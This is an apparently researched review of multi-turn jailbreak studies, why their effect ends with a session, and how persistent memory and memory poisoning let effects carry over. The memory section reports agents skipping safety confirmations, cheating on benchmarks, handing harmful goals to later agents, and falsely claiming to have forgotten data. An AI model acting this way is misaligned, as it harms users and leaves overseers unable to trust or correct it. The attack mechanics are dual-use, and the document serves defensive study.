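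Five conversations with one small model are a small sample, and all five attacks succeeded, so there were no failed ones to compare them with. The classifier was also trained only on single exchanges, so some of the change it measured could come from its lack of training on long conversations rather than a real shift in how the model represents harm. The failure of circuit breakers is the better supported of the two findings because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

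### How many of the turns matter

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested whether multi-turn attacks work mainly by accumulating context. If they do, removing early turns should weaken them. The researchers took attacks that had worked, deleted the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. If the shortened attack scored about as well as the original, the deleted messages had not been necessary at that point.

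They call the shortest sequence that passes this test the effective horizon:

**H = the smallest k for which score(last k messages) ≥ original score − ε**

The small allowance ε stops trivial differences in score from counting. Dividing the horizon H by the total number of messages gives a ratio between 0 and 1. A five-message attack that still works with only the last two messages has a horizon of 2 and a ratio of 0.4.

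The researchers applied this to two automated attack methods and 200 harmful requests, with at most five turns per conversation. For attacks of three or more turns, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6. Few five-turn attacks had succeeded, so they repeated the test for one method with 1,500 requests and got 111 successful five-turn attacks, with an average ratio of 0.51. For two-turn attacks, the averages were 0.73 and 0.68. A two-turn attack can only score 0.5, if the final message works alone, or 1, so more than half of them must have been single-message jailbreaks that the attacker needed two turns to find.

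That last point limits what can be concluded about the deleted turns. A message that is useless in the replay may have been essential the first time, because the attacker used the model's answer to decide what to ask next. The horizon measures how much conversation history the model needs but leaves out how much exploration the attacker needs. It may also be slightly too short, because it is defined by the shortest version that passed, and a model's replies vary between runs, so a shortened attack can sometimes pass by luck.

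This result and the activation study don't fit neatly with either accumulation or organisation as an explanation. Neither study suggests that length alone matters much, since one earlier exchange often changed the activations sharply and half of the messages could often be dropped. But an attack in which every step supported the next would not work so easily without its first half. Part of the benefit of many turns probably comes from search, because each reply gives the attacker information and another chance.

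*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) took five attacks apart and swapped components between them. The component that writes the messages accounted for most of the difference in success, and the two strongest attacks based each message on the conversation so far. Running one fixed strategy repeatedly, with some randomness, eventually did about as well as drawing up a varied list of strategies beforehand.

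### How budgets and judges change the ranking

An attack that works partly by searching will succeed more often when it has more turns and retries. Papers on multi-turn jailbreaks usually test a complete system with its own limits on both and its own judge, so a higher success rate may come from a better attack, higher limits or a more lenient judge.

*MT-JailBench* separates these influences. Zhang and colleagues ran the five attacks on the same 159 harmful behaviours, first with each attack's original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model and used the attack's own judge to decide whether it had succeeded. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges with few retries, and counted a success only if three judges all agreed. The table compares the two set-ups on two of the four models tested.

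| Attack | GPT-4o, original settings | GPT-4o, controlled | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Under the controlled conditions, Crescendo rises from last place to second on GPT-5, and Chain of Attack falls from first to third, with about a seventh of its original success rate. A reader of the original papers would have misjudged which attack defenders should worry about most and thought GPT-5 far easier to jailbreak than it was under those conditions.

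The budget and the judge each affect the measured success rate separately. With the original judges, cutting the budget on GPT-5 lowered Chain of Attack's success rate from 81.1% to 45.9% but left Crescendo's almost unchanged. With the original budget, requiring three judges to agree lowered FITD's rate from 71.1% to 12.0%. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o rose by five percentage points when its budget shrank, probably by chance, which gives some idea of how much these figures can vary between runs.

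Requiring the judges to be unanimous makes the test stricter but not necessarily more accurate. It can only lower the measured success rate, and one judge that misses real successes is enough to make that rate too low. The controlled figures are therefore better for comparing attacks than for estimating how often a model actually fails.

The FITD result also matters for the comparison of direct requests, repetition and escalation, because Li and colleagues tested FITD-type escalation. If their judge was as lenient as FITD's own, the 71% for GPT-4o may be much too high. Escalation's advantage over repetition would also shrink if the judge wrongly counted long, cooperative but harmless conversations as successes more often than it did refusals.

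Success rates for single-message attacks also depend on how replies are judged, sometimes even more strongly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight attacks on three small, older open-weight models. Translation into low-resource languages ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when the judge only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the reply gave specific and convincing help. The team examined 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

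In their tests too, a ranking reversed when the number of attempts changed. One attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings, but trailed it by 50 points after the researchers allowed both the same number of candidate replies. They also changed the structure of the search at the same time, so they can't attribute the whole reversal to the number of replies.

The list of forbidden requests can also distort a result if it includes harmless ones, because answering those is not a jailbreak even if the judge counts it as one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that answering only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The original evaluation had reported success rates above 80% for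 that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence of a weakness.

### The arithmetic of retries

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

Suppose *p* is 2%. One try fails 98% of the time, and 50 tries all fail with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 64%.

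An attack's measured success rate depends on both the number of tries and the rule for combining them. The usual rule counts a request as jailbroken if any try succeeds, while *The Great Pretender* (2026) requires every try to succeed. If a request works half of the time, the chance that it counts as jailbroken after ten tries is 99.9% under the usual rule and 0.1% under the stricter one. The usual rule suits an attacker who needs a harmful answer only once, but the stricter rule is better for testing whether an attack works reliably or only occasionally.

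In another test of plain requests, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 requests 100 times at the default randomness setting. Every request succeeded at least once according to the phrase-matching judge, and half did according to the stricter judge. A single refusal from this model was therefore weak evidence that it would keep refusing.

Real tries are rarely independent with equal chances of success, and the simple formula usually overstates how much further tries help. One reason is that requests differ in difficulty. If every request works on 2% of tries, 64% of requests will succeed within 50 tries. If half of the requests work on 4% of tries and the other half never work, the average is still 2% per try, but only about 44% will succeed within 50 tries. If one request in 50 always works and the rest never do, the rate stays at 2% however often the attacker tries.

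Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this variation into their estimate. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *n*, the share of requests that still hasn't succeeded after *n* tries is then roughly

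**c × n^(−α)**

Here *c* is a constant, and α is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. If α is 0.4, doubling the number of tries removes only about a quarter of the remaining failures. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this slow decline to averaging. For any one problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, but the average over many problems shrinks far more slowly if enough of them are nearly impossible.

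Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of about two percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Single-try success rates are therefore not enough to show which attack is more dangerous when an attacker can keep trying.

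The same effect appeared when Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of Llama 2's replies to plain harmful requests. The average success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose considerably. More randomness lowered the odds for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had previously had practically none, and repetition turned those small chances into successes.

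Tries can also influence each other, because repeated requests in one conversation share a history that includes the earlier refusals. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, direct requests succeeded 34% of the time on Llama 3. Even two independent tries at that rate would have succeeded at least once 56% of the time, but repeated asking reached only 37%. Some of the shortfall must come from requests that the model would refuse every time, and some may come from the refusals already in the context. Adaptive attacks can have the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first.

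More turns help a multi-turn attacker on recent models. Wei, Lee and Erichson ran the X-Teaming attack for five turns on the 159 behaviours used in *MT-JailBench*. It succeeded on 13.8% of them with GPT-5.6 Luna, 46.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 80.5% with the older Llama 3.3 70B. When they continued the failed conversations for another five turns, the rates rose to 22.0%, 54.7% and 90.6%.

### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

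The broadest recent measurement comes from a report Cisco published in May 2026. Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with about 30,000 single-message attacks and 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time.

Spreading an attack over several turns made it more successful against some models and less successful against others. The success rate rose from 18.10% with single messages to 73.35% over several turns for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. It fell from 34.05% to 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and also fell for the two other Nova models. A model's resistance to single messages therefore poorly predicted its resistance to multi-turn attacks.

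The differences don't cleanly measure the effect of extra turns. The single messages were disguised attacks rather than plain requests, and Cisco had chosen them partly because they often worked. A model especially vulnerable to those disguises could easily look worse on single messages. Cisco also calculated success rates per attack rather than per conversation, and the average conversation contained nearly five attacks. Counting every conversation with at least one successful attack would have produced higher rates.

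The tests covered the models alone, without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed against the chatbots most people use. In a blog post on the results, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model and mentions its own product for doing so. However, *MT-JailBench* supports the central finding. It also found that multi-turn attacks sometimes worked on GPT-5, even with a small budget and three judges who had to agree.

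## Why the effect ends with the session

Generating a reply uses the model's weights without changing them. A conversational jailbreak therefore exists only in the text of the conversation and in temporary data computed from it. A new session normally contains neither, so the model is as likely to refuse as it was before the jailbreak.

### How the model produces one token

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer turns each token in the context into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors in two steps. Attention combines information from different tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. As Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026) note in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, attention is the only operation that lets one token affect another,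 so an earlier message can influence a reply only through attention.

For the attention step, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the information that would be useful at that point in the text, the key represents the kind of information a token offers, and the value is the information itself. The layer compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of each token so far:

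**score = (q·k) / √d**

The product *q·k* is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The layer then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives shares that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The attention output is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by these shares.

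Jailbreak text adds keys and values to the attention calculation, which changes the vector that the feed-forward network receives, but the weight matrices stay the same. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's vector into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them.

### The key-value store

In a chat model, each token's attention covers only that token and the ones before it, so adding text at the end never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens. The software can therefore keep them in a temporary store, usually called the KV cache, instead of recalculating them for every new token. It fills the store by processing the whole prompt at once, then generates the reply one token at a time, adding each new token's keys and values to the store. According to *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), the store makes the computation for each new token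 grow in proportion to the context's length instead of its square.

This store is the closest thing a running model has to a memory of the conversation, and it can get large. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model whose 34 layers each store a key and a value of 1,024 numbers apiece for every token. At two bytes per number, the store takes up 136 kilobytes per token, and more than 100 megabytes after 20 turns of conversation.

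The software can recalculate everything in the store from the text and the weights. Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with up to 4 billion weights, generating 30 tokens with the store and 30 without it. They always chose the most probable token so that chance played no part, and the output was identical every time. Their argument depends on the design of the transformer rather than its size, so it should apply to larger models too. If the store is deleted but the text remains, the software needs extra time to recalculate it, but no information is lost. If the text is deleted as well, the model retains nothing from the conversation.

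### Why a new chat starts clean

Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the company's programming interface as stateless, which means that the developer's software normally sends the full conversation history with every request. The developer can write the assistant messages in that history, and the model has no record of its own to check them against. Many-shot jailbreaking also relies on supplying an invented history.

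Some services store the conversation so that the customer doesn't have to send it again, but this doesn't change the model. OpenAI offers conversation objects that a developer can continue in another session or on another device, though it still bills earlier tokens as input when they contribute to a new response. Anthropic is testing stored threads that expire five minutes after the last request and disappear within an hour of it.

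Opening a new chat resets the history to the system prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The user has to repeat the jailbreak, and it may fail this time because the model samples its replies at random.

Unlike starting a new chat, reopening an old conversation restores its history. If that history made the model likely to comply, it will probably do so again, even days later. The effect ends when the text leaves the context, which may be long after the user closes the browser. A product with persistent memory can also put some of the text, or notes about it, into a new chat.

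### Why one user's jailbreak does not affect another's conversation

A provider can run many conversations on one copy of the weights, often at the same time on the same machine. The attention calculation for a token covers only the sequence that contains it, so one user's messages don't influence another user's replies. The conversations share V and the weights, but each has its own history.

With prompt caching, temporary data from a jailbroken conversation can outlast the request that produced it. To save computing, a provider can keep the key-value store after a request has finished and reuse it for a later one. OpenAI keeps this data for at least 30 minutes by default on its newer models and offers a minimum of 12 hours at a higher price. On some older models, it keeps the data for up to 24 hours. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the standard cache usually clears after five to ten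 minutes without activity and always within an hour of its last use, according to Microsoft's *prompt caching* guide.

Prompt caching doesn't spread a jailbreak to other users, because OpenAI's system reuses cached data only when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. Even a small difference near the start prevents reuse of everything after it. The cached keys and values for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are what the model would have calculated anyway. A second user could reuse the data from a jailbreak only by sending the same jailbreak, which would have had the same effect without the cache.

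Caching can still create a privacy risk. Someone who submits guessed text could learn from a cache hit that another user had already sent it. OpenAI suggests that developers give each customer a separate cache key to help prevent this, and Microsoft doesn't share caches between Azure subscriptions. Such a leak would reveal what another user wrote but wouldn't change how the model responds to anyone.

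### When early text drops out of the context window

The context window limits how much text a model can use at once, including its reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the model's training data. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have windows of one million tokens. By the estimate in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, that is roughly 2,500 pages. Most chats never get that long, but an agent working through many files can fill the window.

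When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software around the model determines what happens. Anthropic's API rejects a prompt longer than the window. Chat products can drop the oldest text to make room for new messages. A service can also replace the early part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Model settings also affect what stays in the context. Newer Claude models keep their reasoning from earlier turns by default, while some older ones discard it.

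Once a message has dropped out of the context, it has no keys or values and can't directly affect the next token. The jailbreak may still continue, because the model's replies to that message can remain in the context. Wei, Lee and Erichson found that the later messages of a long jailbreak were often enough on their own, so losing the opening will not reliably stop it.

A summary might keep the false premise of a jailbreak but not its exact wording, or it might omit the premise. Dropping old text can also help the attacker, since it might remove an early refusal that made later refusals more likely. Text may also lose influence while it is still in the context window. Anthropic warns that models become less accurate and recall less as the context grows.

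Some models also limit attention within the context. In sliding-window attention, a layer keeps keys and values only for the most recent tokens. Gemma 3 4B does this in 29 of its 34 layers, while the other five cover the whole context. An early message can still affect a new token through those five layers, or indirectly through the tokens in between.

### Context as an equivalent change to the weights

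In one mathematical sense, a conversation acts like a change to the weights. Researchers have long suspected that in-context learning is related to training on the same examples. In July 2025, Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved in *Learning without training* that any context affects a simplified transformer layer in the same way as a particular change to its feed-forward weights.

The proof compares how the model processes the same token with and without the context. Let *a* be the attention output without the context, and let δ be the difference that the context makes, so the output with the context is *a* + δ. The feed-forward network first multiplies this vector by a weight matrix *W*, which gives *W*(*a* + δ).

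Now suppose the context is missing and the attention output is just *a*. To get the same result, the matrix would have to change by an amount Δ*W* that satisfies

**(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)**

Subtracting *Wa* from both sides leaves Δ*W a* = *W*δ. Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

**ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²**

Here *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row, and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the column *W*δ by the row *a*ᵀ gives a matrix. When that matrix multiplies *a*, the product *a*ᵀ*a* cancels ‖*a*‖² and leaves *W*δ, as required. The formula works whenever *a* is not zero.

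A small example uses vectors with two entries, with each matrix written row by row:

**W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], a = (1, 0), δ = (0, 1)**

With the context, the input to the matrix is *a* + δ = (1, 1). The first row gives 1 + 2 = 3 and the second gives 0 + 1 = 1, so the result is (3, 1).

For the calculation without the context, *W*δ is (2, 1) and ‖*a*‖² is 1. The formula gives

**ΔW = [[2, 0], [1, 0]]**

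The changed matrix *W* + Δ*W* is [[3, 2], [1, 1]]. Multiplying it by *a* = (1, 0) gives its first column, which is again (3, 1). The rest of the network receives the same numbers either way, so its output is the same.

Removing the context returns the attention output to *a* and makes δ zero, so *W*δ and Δ*W* are also zero. The formula that describes a jailbreak as a change to the weights therefore also explains why the change disappears with the context.

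### Limits of the equivalence

Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the computer never calculates it. The computer multiplies the original *W* by *a* + δ, and the changed matrix appears only in the mathematical description. No file or memory contains a modified model that someone could copy or a later user could encounter.

The update also differs from token to token, because *a* and δ do. Another token in the same conversation might have *a* = (0, 1) and δ = (1, 0). With the context, its result is again (3, 1). The matrix from the previous example would give (2, 1), the same as with no context. The correct update for this token is [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. In general, no single change to the weights exactly reproduces the effect of a conversation on every token.

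The short formula also leaves out the skip connections in real transformers, which add a layer's input back to its output and so let some of the context's effect bypass the feed-forward network. Dherin and colleagues therefore add a second update, which changes the network's output bias, a vector added to its result. They checked this fuller version on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

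Two later papers bring the mathematics closer to the models people use. One of them, *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025), covers designs such as Gemma and Llama, which have no output bias to absorb the second update. It adjusts other weights instead and extends the proof to models with many layers, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward networks for each token.

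They then tested the result on Gemma 3 and Falcon. For each new token, they calculated new weights from the prompt and the reply so far, then ran the model without any of that text. In 32-bit arithmetic, Gemma chose the same tokens as the original model did with the full context. In a common but less precise 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5%, but a more stable version of the calculation raised it to 100%.

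*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended the formula to every position in the text and any layer in the stack. It also included layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between steps, and placed the skip connections where standard transformers have them. The theory closely matched the behaviour of small transformers trained to fit straight lines, but it covers only one step of token generation at a time.

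The equivalence can't explain why one conversation overcomes a refusal and another does not, because it holds for any context, including a shopping list, and even for an untrained model with random weights. Goldwaser and colleagues also caution that the existence of an equivalent update doesn't prove that the model is running a learning algorithm.

### Comparisons with real fine-tuning

A stronger claim is that the implicit update resembles the update from training on the same examples. If so, a model's behavior after a prompt full of harmful examples might be a reasonable guide to its behavior after fine-tuning on them.

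Dherin and colleagues tested this with a transformer trained on linear regression problems. They gave it examples in its context and calculated the implicit update after each one. Separately, they fine-tuned the feed-forward weights on the same examples. Errors on new problems fell similarly under both methods, and the two sets of changes pointed in similar directions. The researchers also showed that, with a simplified form of attention and specially chosen weights, the context has exactly the same effect as one step of training.

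Evidence from LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, is less favourable to the idea that learning from examples in the context is equivalent to gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) found that putting examples in the context changed the model's output probabilities differently from training on them. The two methods also differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

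The results are compatible because they concern different claims. Dherin and colleagues proved that some equivalent update exists, whether or not it resembles the result of training. The close resemblance to fine-tuning was found in small models solving a simple mathematical task. Shen and colleagues' experiment is closer to the way people use chat models, so the effects of a jailbreak prompt are probably a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning on the same text.

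Making the temporary effect approximately permanent takes a deliberate extra step. Dherin and colleagues calculated the updates for a set of sample inputs and found the single matrix that best fitted them all, which they call a "thought patch". In a one-layer transformer, patches fitted to more samples worked better on new inputs. Adding such a patch to the stored weights modifies the model, and the change no longer depends on the original text.

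### How a training step differs

Training changes the weights directly. The basic step is

**θ′ = θ − η∇L**

The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights before the step, and θ′ for the weights after it. The loss *L* measures how far the model's output is from the output the trainer wants. Its gradient, ∇*L*, gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest, so subtracting it reduces the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

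The matrix from the earlier example can show the difference. Suppose that a trainer wants the input (1, 0) to produce (3, 1) without any context. The original matrix gives (1, 0), so the error is (1, 0) − (3, 1) = (−2, −1). If the loss is half the squared length of this error, its gradient is the error multiplied by the input as a row:

**∇L = [[−2, 0], [−1, 0]]**

With a learning rate of 1, subtracting the gradient gives [[3, 2], [1, 1]], the same matrix as *W* + Δ*W* with the context present. The two match whenever the target is the output with context and the learning rate is 1/‖*a*‖².

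The numbers are the same, but the change now lasts. After a conversation ends, the stored matrix is still [[1, 2], [0, 1]], and an unrelated input of (2, 1) still gives (4, 1). After the training step, the trainer saves the new matrix, and the same input gives (8, 3). The trainer never used that input as an example, but its output changed because it passes through the same weights.

A real training run repeats this step on many examples and usually adjusts weights throughout the model. That copy of the model then uses the saved weights for every later input, including the first message of a new chat, so harmful fine-tuning can remove refusals permanently. To restore the old behaviour, someone has to train the model again or go back to an earlier copy of its weights.

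A conversation can contribute to a later version of a model if the developer includes it in the training data. OpenAI doesn't train on data sent through its API without the customer's explicit consent. Even with consent, the weights change only in a separate training run, and users encounter the change only if the developer releases the resulting model.

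## What can carry over to later sessions without any change to the weights

A new session starts without the jailbreak because its history doesn't include the old conversation. But text from that conversation can be kept elsewhere. Users can save the prompt and the answer, and an assistant can save notes and read them back into later chats. A provider can also train its next model on old conversations, and what began as an effect of the context would then become a change to the weights.

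### Reusing a prompt and keeping the answer

Anyone who finds a working prompt can paste it into a new session or publish it for others to try. The prompt keeps working until the provider adds a filter or retrains or withdraws the model. The provider of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so the prompt will still work on those.

Trying to get around a refusal is fairly common. In the survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), about 28% of roughly 830 chatbot users had deliberately tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused, and half of those had tried several times. These figures include people whose attempts failed.

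It is harder to tell how long shared prompts stay in use. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulated their spread with voting data from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people posted and rated jailbreak prompts. The simulation assumed that novices choose prompts in proportion to their total votes, while experienced users choose the ones gaining votes fastest. Its purpose was to create realistic test data for detectors, so it isn't evidence of how people reused the prompts or how quickly providers responded.

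The answer outlasts the session too. A provider can delete the conversation or close the account, but it can't take back text that the user has copied. If the user wanted one piece of information, it hardly matters that the model would refuse to give it the next day. Splitting a goal across sessions depends on the user being able to keep the answers from earlier ones.

### How persistent memory works

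Persistent memory is notes that an assistant stores outside its weights and reads back into later sessions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life cycle of this memory into six phases. Three of them, writing, storing and retrieving, are enough to explain how an effect carries over.

The assistant first writes a note, either because the user asks it to remember something or because the software automatically extracts facts from the conversation. The software then stores the note and indexes it so that it can find it later. When a new message arrives, the software searches for related notes and adds them to the context. In the notation used earlier, the history at the start of a new session becomes

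**history = system prompt + R(query, M)**

Here M is everything in the memory store, and R(query, M) is the set of notes that the software selects for the current query. The weights do not change. A note that makes harmful replies more likely can do so in every session in which R returns it. If R returns nothing, the history and the probabilities of all possible replies are the same as they would be without memory.

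An ordinary file can do the same job if an agent writes to it in one session and reads it in another. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which system prompts gave agents harmful goals, which the agents could save for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. The second model never received the original system prompt, so it must have got the goals from the saved text.

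Some systems store a model's internal numbers instead of readable text. Some of these systems reuse the numbers even when the new prompt begins differently, which prompt caching does not do. Lin and colleagues cite one study in which reusing the numbers led to different decisions than recalculating them from the same visible text, because the stored numbers still carried information from the earlier context. Someone reading only the text would not find that influence.

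### How much a note can change later sessions

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that run the same tasks in new sessions with and without a note from an earlier session. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the agent recorded this in a note. The researchers then loaded the note into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details.

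Agents skipped a necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs when they had no note summarizing an earlier conversation. With such a note loaded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Nobody had attempted a jailbreak. In the notes, the agents had turned permission for one chore into a general rule, and a judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. Loading the original conversation instead of the note usually had a weaker effect, so the agents' summaries made the problem worse.

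Liang and colleagues loaded the notes automatically, so their figures apply to sessions where the software has already retrieved the note. The effect also varies by model. In another experiment, agents wrote notes while correctly repairing outdated software tests, and the researchers then measured cheating on a coding benchmark. The notes raised the cheating rate from 29% to 74% for Opus 4.8 but only from 18% to 19% for Fable 5.

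In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents decide what to save. In a first chat, a user made a questionable claim. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked related questions in a new chat. Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Newer models relied on the claim less often. GPT-6 Sol did so in about 15% of runs overall in one framework and 13% in the other.

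The gap between 68.1% and 35.6% may overstate the effect of saving, because agents may have been more likely to save claims they already accepted. But Mao and colleagues also ran experiments with the model MiniMax-M3 in which they intervened on what was saved. Correcting the saved note reduced reliance on the claim by about six percentage points, while a strong instruction not to save the claim reduced reliance to the level of runs with no saved claim.

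In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that memory can become "silently authoritative" in this way, turning a temporary failure into a lasting one.

Harmless notes can also weaken refusals. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests with and without memories of ordinary conversations about things like hobbies and work. They tested five memory systems, each adding three memories to the request.

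| Model | Harmful replies without memory | With memory, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Guo and colleagues report these as relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%, which correspond to about 4 to 22 percentage points. In another test, with GPT-4o, the rate rose mainly when the memories and the request shared a theme, such as money troubles and financial crime. The researchers think the memories suggest an innocent reason for asking. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current rates may be quite different.

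These three studies used ordinary conversations and mistaken claims rather than saved jailbreaks. They show that a note can change a model's behaviour in a new session, including how often it refuses. They don't measure how often an assistant would save the text of a successful jailbreak.

### Why deleting one note may not be enough

If a single note causes the effect, deleting that note ends it, because R can no longer return the note. But the same information may be in several places. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how memory software shows a language model old notes while the model writes new ones, so a detail can pass from a message to a note and then to a summary. In one test, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Deleting an original message leaves the memories written from it in place.

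*MemCut* (2026) measured what remained of 456 facts after deletion. The assistants' ability to answer questions about the facts through ordinary retrieval fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, but a model given the surviving relevant entries directly could still recover 85% to 99% of the facts. Ordinary retrieval matters more for later behaviour, since an entry that never enters the context can't affect a reply. In a system that stored raw messages, ordinary retrieval still recovered 57% to 60% of the facts.

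An assistant's claim to have forgotten something is unreliable. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) found that current models failed to delete information on request even when they told the user they had forgotten it. Ohrimenko proposes recording which messages depend on which others, so that the software can find everything it needs to remove.

Thorough deletion can destroy useful memories. Lin and colleagues describe a system that deletes every note written with the unwanted text in its context. Forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the system summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time.

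The same problem affects recovery from an attack. Attacks on memory have worked on 2026 assistants, including every combination of agent software and model that Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested in *MemSecBench*. When the agents then had to repair their memory without being told which note was bad, they removed or neutralised it in 86.3% of cases on average. They did this and kept all the required good notes in only 56.1%.

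### Binding a note's authority to its origin

A provider can also leave an untrusted note in memory but limit what the note can cause. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, June 2026) presents a defence of this kind against text that a third party has planted in something the assistant reads, such as a web page.

When the assistant saves a note, separate monitoring software labels it by where the information came from: the user, a trusted tool, the assistant itself or an outside source. The label stays with the information when the assistant rewrites it, so a summary of an untrusted web page remains untrusted even though it may look like the assistant's own work.

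The monitor checks the labels before any consequential action, such as a payment. If an important detail, such as the recipient, comes from an untrusted note, the monitor allows the action only if at least two independent trusted sources support that detail or the user confirms that exact action.

Louck tested whether a delay weakened the attacks by running zero, one, two, four or eight other sessions between saving a note and using it. Without the defence, attacks succeeded 51% to 61% of the time across these delays. This persistence is unsurprising because a stored note does not degrade over time. With the defence, no attacks succeeded at any delay, and in a larger test none of 4,032 succeeded, compared with 31.2% against unprotected agents.

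The eight models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most were from 2025. Without protection, the most obvious attacks succeeded 10% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 68% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the unprotected rates vary so much between models, they are a poor guide to newer ones. The 0% rate with the monitor is more likely to hold for newer models, because the monitor makes its decision outside the model.

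In these tests, agents completed 95.9% of legitimate tasks with or without the defence. When Louck no longer let trusted sources support outside information, task completion fell to 77%, which means much of the memory's usefulness depended on that support.

The remaining drawback is that protected agents ask for more confirmations. They always asked the user before taking a legitimate action that relied on unsupported outside information, whereas unprotected agents took every such action automatically. How often users would face these questions in everyday use depends on how often two trusted sources are available, which Louck did not measure. Users may also tire of the questions, as the scripted users did in Liang and colleagues' experiments, where their requests to stop asking led to the unsafe notes.

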